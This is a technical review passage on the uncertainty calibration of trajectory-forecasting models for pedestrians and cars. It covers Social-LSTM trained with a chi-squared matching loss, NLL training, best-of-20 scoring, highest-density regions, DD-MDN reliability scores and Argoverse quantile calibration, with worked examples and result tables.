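Social-LSTM, which Alahi and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a neural network that reads a pedestrian's past positions one at a time and takes account of people nearby. It forecasts the pedestrian's position at each moment as a single Gaussian, so it is clear which ellipse to test, unlike with Trajectron++. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained it with three losses without changing its architecture, which helps to show how much of its miscalibration comes from the loss. They also retrained VLSTM, a plain LSTM without information about neighbours, and Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN, which represent pedestrians as connected points in a graph.

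### Matching the chi-squared curve

If a Gaussian forecast is calibrated, its squared Mahalanobis distances follow the chi-squared distribution, with half of them below 1.39 and 95 percent below 5.99. Cheraghi Pouria and her co-authors turn this test into a training loss. At each time step, they compute d² for every pedestrian. They then estimate F̂(c), the share of distances that are at most c, at points spaced 0.01 apart from zero to the largest distance. The calibration loss is the average absolute gap between this curve and the chi-squared curve F(c) = 1 − e^(−c/2):

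L_CDF = (1/k) Σⱼ |F̂(cⱼ) − F(cⱼ)|

where k is the number of points.

A network learns through small adjustments that lower its loss, but a small change in an ellipse usually leaves the number of pedestrians inside it unchanged, so simple counting would not work here. The researchers therefore use kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed distance with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves together. F̂ then rises smoothly at each distance instead of jumping, so small changes in the ellipses change the loss.

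The average gap is about 0.16 for the ten pedestrians in the earlier counting example, whose distances range from 0.2 to 9.8. If the model increased every standard deviation by a third, each distance would shrink by 44 percent and the average gap would fall to about 0.03.

The formula compares the two curves only up to the largest distance, so a single very large distance can lower the loss. If the worst of the ten distances were 100 instead of 9.8, the forecast would be worse, but the loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.11, because most of the comparison points would lie far out, where the curves differ by only 0.1.

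The calibration loss cannot make forecasts accurate by itself, since a model could put its mean in the wrong place and enlarge the ellipse until coverage was right. The full loss therefore includes the error of the predicted mean:

L = β L_CDF + average |μ − x|

The weight β is between 1 and 4, depending on the network. The researchers call the added term a mean squared error, but their formula uses absolute errors, which give less weight to very large misses than squared errors do.

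### Three versions of Social-LSTM

The comparison includes standard NLL training, NLL with an added penalty, and the new loss. *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024) proposed the penalty, which is a fixed weight times the Mahalanobis distance between the forecast and the true position. The table averages the results over four parts of the ETH/UCY recordings (ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV). The figures in brackets are ΔESV, observed minus ideal coverage.

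| Training loss | 1σ region (ideal 39%) | 2σ region (ideal 86%) | 3σ region (ideal 99%) | Average gap over 100 levels | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 54% (+0.147) | 78% (−0.077) | 89% (−0.098) | 12.0 points | 0.95 m |
| NLL and Mahalanobis penalty | 74% (+0.353) | 92% (+0.056) | 96% (−0.026) | 24.8 points | 1.27 m |
| Chi-squared matching | 48% (+0.088) | 83% (−0.027) | 94% (−0.049) | 7.0 points | 0.77 m |

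With NLL training, the one-sigma region contains too many true positions and the three-sigma region too few, so whether the model is overconfident depends on the level tested. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues describe it as overconfident at one and two sigma, but its one-sigma score is positive, which indicates underconfidence. The three-sigma region should miss about 1 percent of pedestrians but misses 11 percent, which is a concern for a planner that relies on avoiding that region.

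Rescaling all the ellipses by one factor would not fix this model's coverage. Its one-sigma coverage is what standard deviations 24 percent too large would give, while its three-sigma coverage is what standard deviations 30 percent too small would give. The errors are not Gaussian, because many are small and more are very large than a Gaussian would produce.

The new loss has the best averages, but the improvement varies greatly by scene. It reduced the average gap from 17.7 to 4.6 points on ZARA and from 9.8 to 4.2 on UNIV, but only from 11.3 to 10.2 on HOTEL and from 9.1 to 8.8 on ETH. The Mahalanobis penalty did better on ETH, with a gap of 5.4 points. Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from ETH, where the displacement error fell from 2.26 to 1.58 metres. Over the other three scenes, the errors of the NLL version and the new one differ by about a centimetre.

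The researchers tuned the training settings for their own loss but kept the originally published settings for NLL. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tuning, because settings such as the length of training affect how much a network overfits, or learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new cases.

### Does NLL training cause overconfidence?

In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic and colleagues treat rewarding smaller regions as a general fault of log-probability training. Golchoubian and colleagues give the same reason for their penalty. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues add that d² is a term in the NLL formula, so training pushes it towards zero instead of towards the chi-squared distribution.

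Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, take the opposite view because NLL is a strictly proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper score as one whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the distribution that produces the outcomes. It is strictly proper if no other forecast has an equally low average.

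A short calculation settles what NLL favours. Take a round Gaussian forecast with variance v in each direction, and let m be the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The average NLL is

L(v) = ln(2πv) + m/(2v)

Its slope is dL/dv = 1/v − m/(2v²), which is zero when

v = m/2

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lowest when v, the predicted variance in each direction, equals the average squared error per direction, which is half the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions. If v is smaller than that, enlarging the region lowers the loss.

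If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, then m = 2. The average NLL is 2.84 if the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre, 3.47 if it predicts 2 metres, 4.45 if it predicts 0.5 metres and 97 if it predicts 0.1 metres. Halving the predicted standard deviation from its correct value therefore raises the NLL more than doubling it does.

The same calculation works for ellipses. Multiplying all of a model's covariance matrices by a factor s gives the lowest average NLL when s is half the original average d². At that scale, the average d² is 2, which is also the average of the chi-squared distribution. Larger ellipses would reduce d² further but increase the other term in the loss by more.

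This answers the argument that NLL pushes the distances towards zero. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also see a danger in the two terms pulling in opposite directions, since training might settle at one extreme, but this opposition gives the region a best size. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) describes the same trade-off as the reason NLL discourages both overconfidence and underconfidence.

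The pull towards zero that Ivanovic and his co-authors describe exists only if m is zero. The loss is then ln(2πv), which falls without limit as the region shrinks. No forecaster can make m zero for new pedestrians whose movements are uncertain, but a network can do so on its training data by memorizing the paths.

*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of failure in networks that predict both a mean and a spread. A very flexible network that predicts even one training outcome exactly can shrink the spread at that point to zero. Penalizing complexity in the network that predicts the mean can produce the opposite failure, in which the predicted mean is the same for every input and the spread accounts for all the variation. Good forecasts require balancing the penalties on the mean and the spread.

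Milder overfitting can also reduce coverage. If a network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on training data and 0.7 metres on new pedestrians, NLL training will lead it to predict 0.5. Its 95 percent regions will then contain only 78 percent of the new positions.

The results of Golchoubian and colleagues suggest overfitting. They trained a pedestrian forecaster on recordings from a space shared by people and vehicles near a station in Hamburg. When they trained it with NLL alone, its one-, two- and three-sigma regions covered 16, 40 and 58 percent of the test positions. Its average NLL on the test data was 6.32, compared with 0.54 for the version with the penalty, even though NLL was all it was trained to minimize. Trajectron++, by contrast, had the best NLL on held-out data despite its poor ΔESV, probably because of how its mixture was tested.

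More data should reduce overfitting. Hetzel and colleagues trained simple networks with NLL on three large pedestrian datasets and obtained average reliability scores of 92 to 98 percent, where 100 is perfect calibration. Their networks also forecast mixtures, which can fit errors that a single Gaussian cannot.

Minimizing NLL can correct overconfidence if the loss is computed on data the network has not seen. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) sets aside a tenth of the data after training and finds the scaling factors for different horizons that minimize NLL on that data. A factor above 1 means the regions were too small. For the ten pedestrians in the counting example, the best single factor would increase the standard deviations by a third.

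A distribution of the wrong shape can cause overconfidence at some levels even without overfitting. Suppose 80 percent of pedestrians have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction, 20 percent have errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a model cannot distinguish the two groups. The best single Gaussian under NLL has a variance of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.272, which is a standard deviation of 0.52 metres. Its 50 percent region contains 74 percent of the true positions, but its 95 percent region contains only 91 percent. The NLL version of Social-LSTM shows the same pattern, but its two-sigma coverage is 78 percent, compared with 88 percent in this example, so its regions may also be too small overall.

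*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates another optimization failure with an artificial example in which training settles on very poor estimates. The NLL formula offers a possible explanation, since training corrects a predicted mean in proportion to the error divided by the variance. A model that assigns a large variance to a badly predicted case therefore slows the correction of the mean for that case. This tends to leave forecasts inaccurate and regions large, so it differs from the collapse that Ivanovic and his co-authors describe.

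NLL training is therefore not inherently biased towards small regions. Networks become overconfident when they overfit, when their predicted distribution has the wrong shape, or when conditions change after training. A low training loss rules out none of these, so coverage needs a separate test. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, for example, trains several recent networks with NLL and checks the coverage and area of their regions.

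The Mahalanobis penalty, by contrast, has a built-in bias. Even with perfectly Gaussian errors and unlimited training data, a penalty weight of 1 makes the loss lowest when the predicted standard deviation is 1.36 times the true one, so the one-sigma region covers 60 percent instead of 39. This bias can offset the effect of overfitting, but the two will cancel exactly only by luck. In Social-LSTM the penalty overshot, raising one-sigma coverage from 54 to 74 percent.

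### Why a pooled match is not enough

The chi-squared test combines many forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model's standard deviations might be 20 percent too large at the first six steps and 15 percent too small at the last six.

| Region | Ideal | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–12 | All steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 39% | 51% | 30% | 41% |
| 2σ | 86% | 94% | 76% | 85% |
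| 3σ | 99% | 99.8% | 96% | 98% |

The model's combined figures are closer to the ideal than those of any version of Social-LSTM, but it is underconfident at early time steps and overconfident at late ones. The training formula of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues reduces the risk of such offsetting errors by comparing pedestrians with each other at the same time step. But their tables give only one score per scene for all twelve steps, so they don't show whether coverage falls as the horizon grows. Even a perfect match at every step would not guarantee conditional coverage, such as correct coverage when people turn.

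Gneiting and colleagues analyse an extreme case based on an example by Hamill. A forecaster chooses at random among three faulty forecasts: one with a mean half a unit too high, one with a mean half a unit too low, and one with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The combined cumulative curve still differs from perfect calibration by at most 0.0032. Gneiting and colleagues therefore call forecasts completely calibrated only if every subsequence also passes the test.

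Averaging over scenes has the same effect. With the new loss, Social-LSTM has an average one-sigma score of +0.088, but it scores +0.218 on HOTEL and −0.045 on ZARA. For Social-STGCNN with the new loss, the appendix of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues lists average scores of +0.093 at two sigma and +0.113 at three sigma. The scores for the individual scenes are all negative at both levels, so the averages must have the wrong sign, and the model is overconfident at both.

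In this respect NLL is stricter than chi-squared matching. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a strictly proper score, such as NLL, is lowest on average only if the forecast distribution is correct for practically every input, whether the person is walking straight or turning. The proof concerns the true average over all possible data, and a network trained on a few hundred pedestrians may be far from that minimum. Chi-squared matching does not require a correct forecast for each input even in theory. If the positions of all pedestrians together were Gaussian, a model that ignored each person's past and always forecast that distribution would have a calibration loss of zero.

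### Accuracy and unfamiliar places

The results for DSTIGCN on ETH come close to this extreme. The new loss reduced its average coverage gap from 15.7 to 6.0 points but increased its average displacement error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. The better-calibrated regions were centred on forecasts of little use. Predicting that someone walking at 1.3 metres per second would stand still gives an average error of about 3.4 metres over the same 4.8 seconds.

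Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the large errors to overfitting on the small ETH dataset. When they trained DSTIGCN on the other three datasets and tested it on ETH, the new loss raised the error only from 0.93 to 1.01 metres. They repeated this leave-one-out test for each dataset. The table shows the average coverage gap in percentage points.

| Test data | NLL, familiar place | New loss, familiar place | NLL, unfamiliar place | New loss, unfamiliar place |
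|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 15.7 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| HOTEL | 7.3 | 6.7 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| ZARA | 8.9 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| UNIV | 11.1 | 2.6 | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Average | 10.9 | 5.6 | 19.6 | 15.2 |

The new loss still has a smaller gap than NLL in three of the four unfamiliar places. But its average gap there is nearly three times as large as in familiar places, and larger than NLL's average gap in familiar places. A loss can match the chi-squared curve only on the data used for training. If people at a new location walk faster or change direction more often, the learned ellipses will no longer fit the forecast errors.

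### Effect on a robot's route

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians to test whether better calibration makes robots safer. The robot's planner used model predictive control, repeatedly computing the best route over the next 12 steps from the latest forecasts. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone or getting stuck.

The planner had to keep at least 0.8 metres between the centre of the robot and a pedestrian's predicted position. It also had to keep the estimated probability of a collision below 20 percent. The planner estimated this probability by multiplying the forecast density at the robot's position by an area of about 0.5 square metres. For a round forecast with standard deviation σ, this second rule requires a distance of

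σ √(−2 ln(2.5σ²))

This distance is at most 0.54 metres, so the fixed limit of 0.8 metres is always stricter. When σ is above 0.63 metres, the probability rule would allow the robot to stand on the predicted position, because the forecast is so spread out. The probability rule can matter for long, narrow ellipses. Otherwise, the predicted uncertainty affects the route through a cost that rises as the Mahalanobis distance to a pedestrian falls. Larger ellipses reduce that distance, so the robot keeps further away.

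The table gives the success rate with NLL training, followed by the rate with the new loss.

| Network | ETH (44 runs) | HOTEL (64 runs) | ZARA (108 runs) | UNIV (52 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 77% → 91% | 91% → 89% | 80% → 85% | 83% → 90% |
| Social-LSTM | 86% → 82% | 95% → 91% | 82% → 84% | 85% → 85% |
| Social-STGCNN | 95% → 93% | 80% → 86% | 75% → 77% | 71% → 85% |
| DSTIGCN | 80% → 91% | 94% → 91% | 81% → 84% | 75% → 77% |

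Success rose in ten of the sixteen comparisons and fell in five. Across all runs, it rose from about 83 to 86 percent. The drop for Social-LSTM on ETH, from 86 to 82 percent, was a difference of two runs, and the rise for Social-STGCNN on UNIV, from 71 to 85 percent, was a difference of seven. The runs are also not independent, because the researchers sent the robot on four routes through each stretch of recording.

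Cheraghi Pouria and her co-authors point out that the gains tended to be larger where calibration improved a lot. But there are exceptions. Social-LSTM's average coverage gap on UNIV fell by more than half without any change in success. The NLL version of Social-STGCNN had the highest success rate on ETH, 95 percent, but also the largest average displacement error in the whole experiment, 4.08 metres.

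For Social-STGCNN on UNIV, the new loss cut the collision rate from 29 to 15 percent and hardly lengthened the trips. It also reduced the displacement error by 6 centimetres, so better calibration may not explain the whole improvement. For DSTIGCN on ETH, collisions fell from 20 to 9 percent even though the forecasts became far less accurate. The robot took twice as long to reach its goal and travelled 20.6 metres instead of 15.8, which suggests that collisions fell because it moved more cautiously.

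Golchoubian and colleagues provide further evidence that larger regions can help even when they are badly calibrated. Their Mahalanobis penalty produced one-sigma regions that covered 83 percent of pedestrians, when calibrated regions would cover 39 percent. Using these regions in place of the overconfident forecasts raised the success rate from 84 to 88 percent for a model predictive controller and from 90 to 95 percent for a planner trained by trial and error in simulation. There were about 60 test scenarios, so these gains amount to two or three runs. Neither team reports testing the planner with NLL forecasts whose ellipses were enlarged by a fixed factor, which would be needed to separate the benefit of calibration from that of caution.

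## Models that output many sampled paths: recovering a region from samples

Many of the most accurate pedestrian models return 20 possible paths for each person but no region. Researchers score these models by the best-of-20 average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the true path and the closest of the 20. *A Novel Graph based Trajectory Predictor with Pseudo Oracle* (2020) also trains on the closest of 20 paths. It takes the number 20 from Social GAN, an earlier pedestrian model.

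Scoring this way is practical because a recording shows only one of the possible futures, and some leading models output only paths. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) uses a best-of-6 score partly because two of the methods it compares output exactly six paths and no distribution. But a vehicle can't pick the path closest to the true one, because the true path isn't available in advance, so it needs a probability for each path.

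### Why the score can improve while the probabilities get worse

Suppose 90 percent of pedestrians at a junction walk straight on and 10 percent turn left. If at least one of a model's 20 sampled paths takes the correct branch, the closest path is 0.2 metres off; otherwise it is 4 metres off. A model that samples paths with the correct probabilities produces no left turn in 12 percent of cases (0.9²⁰), so its average best-of-20 error is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.12 × 3.8 = 0.25 metres.

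A second model sends half its paths left. It almost always has at least one path on each branch, and its error is 0.20 metres. This is lower than the first model's error, although the second model overstates the probability of a left turn fivefold. In this example the error is lowest when 47 percent of the paths turn left.

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that errors become deceptively low as the number of sampled paths grows, since one of many paths is bound to fall near the true one. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on forecasting aircraft trajectories, points out that a single accurate path among widely scattered ones gets the same score as a set of paths clustered tightly around the true one.

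*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple model that assumes people keep their present velocity could outperform neural networks. In the 2024 comparison by Hetzel and colleagues, a modified version of that model had a best-of-20 error of 0.28 metres on ETH/UCY, slightly lower than Trajectron++'s 0.30 metres.

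Training with variety loss, which scores only the sampled path closest to the true one, can teach a model the wrong probabilities. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) derive that with many independent samples, this loss is lowest when the sampled density is roughly the square root of the true density, so unlikely positions appear too often. They confirmed the result in a simulation with a one-dimensional Gaussian.

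The effect should be weaker in the plane. If a model draws N samples with density q, the distance from a given point to the closest sample is typically proportional to 1/(Nq) on a line but 1/√(Nq) in the plane. Minimizing the average distance over the true density p gives q proportional to p^(1/2) on a line and p^(2/3) in the plane. If p is Gaussian, the result for the plane makes the standard deviations of q 1.22 times too large. The 50 percent region would then cover 65 percent of outcomes, and the 95 percent region would cover 99 percent.

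Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, show the difference between a good score and a good distribution on Waymo's recordings of road traffic. They trained one network on the predicted path closest to the true one and another with negative log-likelihood (NLL) at each step. The first had a best-of-6 error of 1.05 metres at the end of the path, against 1.22 for the second. They then drew samples from each network's predicted distribution and picked the six end points that would give the lowest expected error if that distribution were correct. With these end points, the NLL network's error fell to 1.02 metres and the other network's rose to 1.08.

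### From paths to a region

Four steps turn sampled paths into a 95 percent region, whose coverage one can then count as usual.

1. Draw many paths, for example 10,000, and take their positions at the chosen time step.
2. Estimate the density with kernel density estimation, this time with a small two-dimensional Gaussian on each sampled position xᵢ: f̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) ÷ 2πh². The width h is called the bandwidth.
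3. Compute the estimated density at a fresh set of sampled positions and find the value that 95 percent of them reach or exceed.
4. Take every place where the density is at least that high as the 95 percent region.

Statisticians call the result a highest-density region. It is the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the forecast probability, because swapping any part of it for an equal area outside would reduce the probability it holds. The third step uses fresh samples because each original sample sits at the center of its own small Gaussian, which biases the estimated density upward there. This bias hardly matters with 10,000 samples, but it does with 20. *Probabilistic Symmetry for Improved Trajectory Forecasting*, an undated paper by anonymous authors, instead finds the region by dividing the plane into a grid of small cells and combining the densest ones.

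Suppose a pedestrian approaches a wall and must turn left or right, with equal probability. After 4.8 seconds the person will be about 4 metres to one side, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction. A single Gaussian fitted to these positions has its mean at the wall, midway between the two outcomes, where nobody goes, and a standard deviation of 4.03 metres along the wall. Its 95 percent ellipse is nearly 20 metres long and covers 38 square metres, but it contains about 97 percent of the true positions, so a coverage test alone would reveal little wrong with it.

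The highest-density region is two round patches, each with a radius of 1.22 metres. Together they contain 95 percent of outcomes and have an area of 9.4 square metres, a quarter of the ellipse's. They also leave the middle free for a robot to pass.

If 80 percent of pedestrians turn left and 20 percent turn right, the patches differ in size. The region contains 97 percent of those who turn left but only 87.5 percent of those who turn right, because extra ground on the left captures more probability. If 2.5 percent turn right, their patch disappears, although overall coverage is still 95 percent. A correct highest-density region can therefore have poor conditional coverage for rare movements.

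### Average and minimum reliability

Hetzel and colleagues compare coverage with the nominal level at 99 levels, from 1 to 99 percent, and at every forecast horizon, then summarize the gaps in two scores. Average reliability is 100 percent minus the average absolute gap, which corresponds to the expected calibration error. Minimum reliability is 100 percent minus the largest gap at any level and horizon. They call a system thoroughly reliable if it reaches 95 percent on the first score and 90 percent on the second.

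Average reliability cannot fall below about 50 percent, although their paper gives 0 as the worst score. If no region ever contained the true position, the gaps would range from 1 to 99 points and average 50. The 64.9 percent they measured for Trajectron++ on ETH/UCY is therefore closer to the worst possible result than to the best.

For a Gaussian whose standard deviations are c times the true ones, with c below 1, the average gap is

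∫₀¹ [(1 − p)^(c²) − (1 − p)] dp = 1/(1 + c²) − 1/2

If the standard deviations are half what they should be, the average gap is 30 points and average reliability is 70 percent. The formula also converts a published score into the coverage of a 95 percent region, if the only fault is that the regions are too small by a constant factor.

The scores are not specific to the 95 percent level. For instance, with a minimum reliability of 94.8 percent, a 95 percent region could still have only 89.8 percent coverage at some horizon.

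In their 2024 paper, Hetzel and his co-authors used the scores to study how long a car must watch a pedestrian. With 2 seconds of observation, their network had an average reliability of 95.2 percent. With 0.1 seconds, reliability fell to 86.7 percent. The 95 percent regions became about 70 percent larger, but this was not enough to match the additional error.

### DD-MDN and its rivals

DD-MDN (Hetzel and colleagues, February 2026) outputs both a density and 20 paths. It refines a list of random numbers in a few steps, using the pedestrian's past positions and a map of walkable ground within 10 metres. The final list supplies the means and covariances of several Gaussians for each of the twelve time steps.

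The network uses one set of weights, which can change from step to step, to combine these Gaussians into a mixture at each step. This mixture gives the prediction region. A second set of weights links the first Gaussian of every step into one path, the second Gaussian of every step into another, and so on. Without this link, the means at successive steps might not form a path that a person could walk.

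The training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the per-step mixtures plus 0.05 times the NLL of the linked paths. The researchers gave the per-step term more weight because they wanted the calibration of the per-step density to drive the training. They did not rescale the regions afterwards. The network discards Gaussians with very low mixture weights.

A separate part of the network turns the linked Gaussians into 20 paths. Each remaining Gaussian contributes at least its central path, and those with higher weights contribute more paths. Part of this component's loss rewards the closest path, as in other models. DD-MDN's best-of-20 error on ETH/UCY was 0.19 metres, against 0.20 for *MoFlow* (2025), one of the most accurate earlier models. A model can therefore output a density and still have a low error on the usual score.

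For competing models that don't output a density, Hetzel and his co-authors estimated one from 10,000 samples. The last column shows each score converted with the formula above, assuming every region is too small by the same factor.

| Test data | Model | Average reliability | Implied coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | LED | 84.4% | 79% |
| ETH | SingularTrajectory | 85.9% | 81% |
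| ETH | DD-MDN | 91.8% | 88% |
| SDD (university campus) | MID | 83.4% | 78% |
| SDD (university campus) | MoFlow | 87.6% | 84% |
| SDD (university campus) | DD-MDN | 94.3% | 91% |
| inD (road junctions) | AgentFormer | 85.8% | 81% |
| inD (road junctions) | Di-Long | 89.2% | 85% |
| inD (road junctions) | DD-MDN | 98.3% | 94% |

Minimum reliability on inD was 77.7 percent for AgentFormer, 84.3 for Di-Long and 94.8 for DD-MDN. On SDD it was 72.8 percent for MID, 77.9 for MoFlow and 84.6 for DD-MDN. By the group's criteria, only DD-MDN on inD was thoroughly reliable.

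The researchers report that models built for accuracy tend to be overconfident, predicting distributions that are too narrow. AgentFormer and Di-Long, the two rival models on inD, fit a simple version of this fault. If their standard deviations were too small by the same factor at every horizon, their average scores would imply minimum scores of about 79 and 84 percent, almost exactly what the researchers measured. Increasing the standard deviations by about a third for AgentFormer and a quarter for Di-Long might then remove most of the gap.

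DD-MDN's score on ETH is no better than that of the group's 2024 network, a plain mixture without diffusion, which had an average reliability of 91.9 percent on the same scene.

Because the standard benchmarks are small, Hetzel and his co-authors also trained DD-MDN on the full SDD, inD and IMPTC collections, with at least 40,000 samples each for training and testing. IMPTC was recorded by sensors at a public road junction. Average reliability was 98 to 99 percent on inD and IMPTC, and minimum reliability was 95 to 98 percent. On SDD, the average was 93.6 percent, slightly lower than on the small benchmark despite the extra data, though the test cases also differed. The researchers suspect that training on SDD stopped too early.

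They repeated these tests with simpler networks in place of the diffusion steps. Diffusion raised average reliability by 0.4 to 3.5 points and minimum reliability by 0.5 to 6.3 points. Since the simpler networks already scored well, most of the calibration probably comes from training a mixture with NLL.

Hetzel et al. acknowledge that DD-MDN can be underconfident in crowds, predicting regions that are too broad. A robot using these regions would see fewer gaps than there are, in the scenes where it most needs to find one. The reliability scores combine crowded and empty scenes, so they do not show how large this problem is.

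### How fair is the comparison?

DD-MDN outputs its density directly, but most of the models it is compared with needed a kernel density estimate, and the paper does not state the bandwidth used. A common choice is Scott's rule, which *FlowATC* uses with 50 samples and a lower limit on the width. In two dimensions, the rule multiplies the standard deviation of the samples by N^(−1/6), where N is the number of samples. This factor is 0.215 for 10,000 samples, which for a single Gaussian raises the measured coverage of a correct 50 percent region only to 52 percent.

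The effect is much larger for the pedestrian at the wall. The rule uses the standard deviation of all the samples along the wall, 4.03 metres, and sets the bandwidth in that direction to 0.87 metres. This doubles the width of both patches along the wall. Even if every sample came from the correct distribution, the 50 percent region would cover 71 percent of outcomes and the 95 percent region would cover 98.5 percent, so a perfect model would look clearly underconfident.

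A bandwidth that is too narrow has the opposite effect. The density splits into separate spikes, and a true position between two of them counts as outside the region even though sampled paths surround it. The rivals could therefore be even more overconfident than reported if the researchers chose a wide bandwidth, or less so if they chose a narrow one. Drawing 10,000 samples from DD-MDN and estimating its density in the same way would show how much the estimation method affects the results, but the paper does not report this test.

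Another difficulty is that some models' 20 paths are not designed to be independent samples. *Leapfrog Diffusion Model for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (2023) introduced LED, which generates its paths together and deliberately makes them dependent so that they spread over different possibilities. In the paper's equations, the component that creates the initial 20 paths has no random input. Repeated runs for the same pedestrian differ only through noise in the last few refinement steps, so 10,000 samples could amount to 500 near-copies of the same 20 paths.

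*MoFlow* also produces its paths together and trains on the one closest to the truth, but it gives each path a score trained to predict which will be closest. A density estimate that weighted all paths equally would lose the information about probability in these scores. The DD-MDN paper does not say how it treated the scores.

MID draws its paths independently, which makes estimating a density from them more reasonable, but its average gap on SDD was still 17 points. FlowChain's density can be calculated without kernel estimation, yet its average reliability in the 2024 comparison on ETH/UCY was 86.5 percent, against 91.1 percent for the group's own mixture. Density estimation alone is therefore unlikely to explain DD-MDN's lead. The low scores for LED and MoFlow show that treating their paths as equally likely samples gives poor regions. Weighting the paths or resizing the regions might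 give better ones.

### Mean regional score and energy score

*Probabilistic Symmetry for Improved Trajectory Forecasting* proposes the mean regional score, which combines the size of a region with its misses. Let A be the area of the region and A′ the area it would have if it grew until its edge passed through the true position. With α = 0.05 for a 95 percent region, the score for one forecast is

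A if the true position is inside, and A + (A′ − A)/α if it is outside

Lower scores are better. The 95 percent ellipse from the first walking example has an area of 7.5 square metres. A pedestrian with d² = 5 is inside the ellipse, so the score is 7.5. One with d² = 6.25 is just outside, so the score rises to 14.0.

Making every region one square metre larger adds 1 to each forecast's score and subtracts 20 from the score of each forecast that misses. The two effects balance when one forecast in 20 misses, so the best size for a Gaussian region gives exactly 95 percent coverage. For forecasts with several peaks, the paper uses the highest-density region instead of the ellipse.

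The paper's results show that a better score doesn't always mean better coverage. The paper introduces PECCO, a network built so that rotating a scene rotates the forecast with it, and tests 90 percent regions for pedestrians 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. PECCO's regions covered 81 to 85 percent of true positions, with a mean regional score of 6.1. An LSTM trained with NLL covered only 22 to 24 percent but had a better (lower) score of 4.5, because its smaller regions more than made up for the misses.

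This is possible because the penalty for a very small region is limited. If a round 90 percent region shrinks to a point, its score approaches ten times the area of the circle through the true position, while its NLL would grow without limit. The LSTM trained directly on the mean regional score had the lowest score, 3.3, but its average NLL was 124, compared with 2.4 for PECCO. Coverage therefore has to be reported alongside this score.

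The energy score avoids density estimation altogether. It is the average distance from the sampled positions to the true one, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of airborne obstacles, uses a score of this type. In the junction example, treat each branch as a single point, with the two points 4 metres apart, and let q be the share of samples that turn left. The average energy score is then

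4(q² − 0.2q + 0.1)

which is lowest at q = 0.1, the true probability of a left turn. The best-of-20 score was lowest at 0.47. Like NLL, however, the energy score does not replace a coverage test.

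## Car forecasts on Argoverse: when the calibration score itself misleads

Argoverse is a collection of road-traffic recordings with detailed lane maps. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it to test forecasts of car movements and concluded that the forecasts were overconfident. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites *CCTR* for the claim that such forecasts are "often uncalibrated in practice". But a perfectly calibrated model would have received almost the same calibration score as the models tested.

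The models observed the traffic for two seconds and forecast the next three. Cao and his co-authors trained four networks, ED-LSTM, HiVT, TNT and LaneGCN, with NLL and drew their calibration curves from 10,000 validation scenarios. They later added a fifth network, AutoBots, and compared ways of correcting all five on another 10,000 scenarios.

### Quantile calibration

The p-quantile of a forecast coordinate is the value that the true coordinate should fall below with probability p. Forecasts of a coordinate are quantile calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the true values fall below their p-quantiles. *RadProPoser* (2025), a system that estimates human poses from radar, uses this one-sided count.

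A car's position has two coordinates. Cao and colleagues counted a case only if both lay below their p-quantiles:

C(p) = share of cases with x ≤ qₓ(p) and y ≤ q_y(p)

They summarized the curve with the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between C(p) and p. Across the five networks, ECE ranged from 0.149 to 0.157 and the maximum error from 0.220 to 0.224. All four curves they plotted lay below the diagonal, which they took as proof of overconfidence.

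To find out which situations were hardest to calibrate, they divided the scenarios into ten groups for each of five factors and computed ECE in every group. ECE tended to rise with speed, acceleration and forecast horizon, and to fall as the number of nearby cars increased. It was highest when the nearest road user was very close or far away.

### Temperature scaling: one factor or many

Temperature scaling multiplies every predicted variance by the same number, the temperature, and leaves the predicted positions unchanged. Forecasters usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, that temperature is half the average squared Mahalanobis distance.

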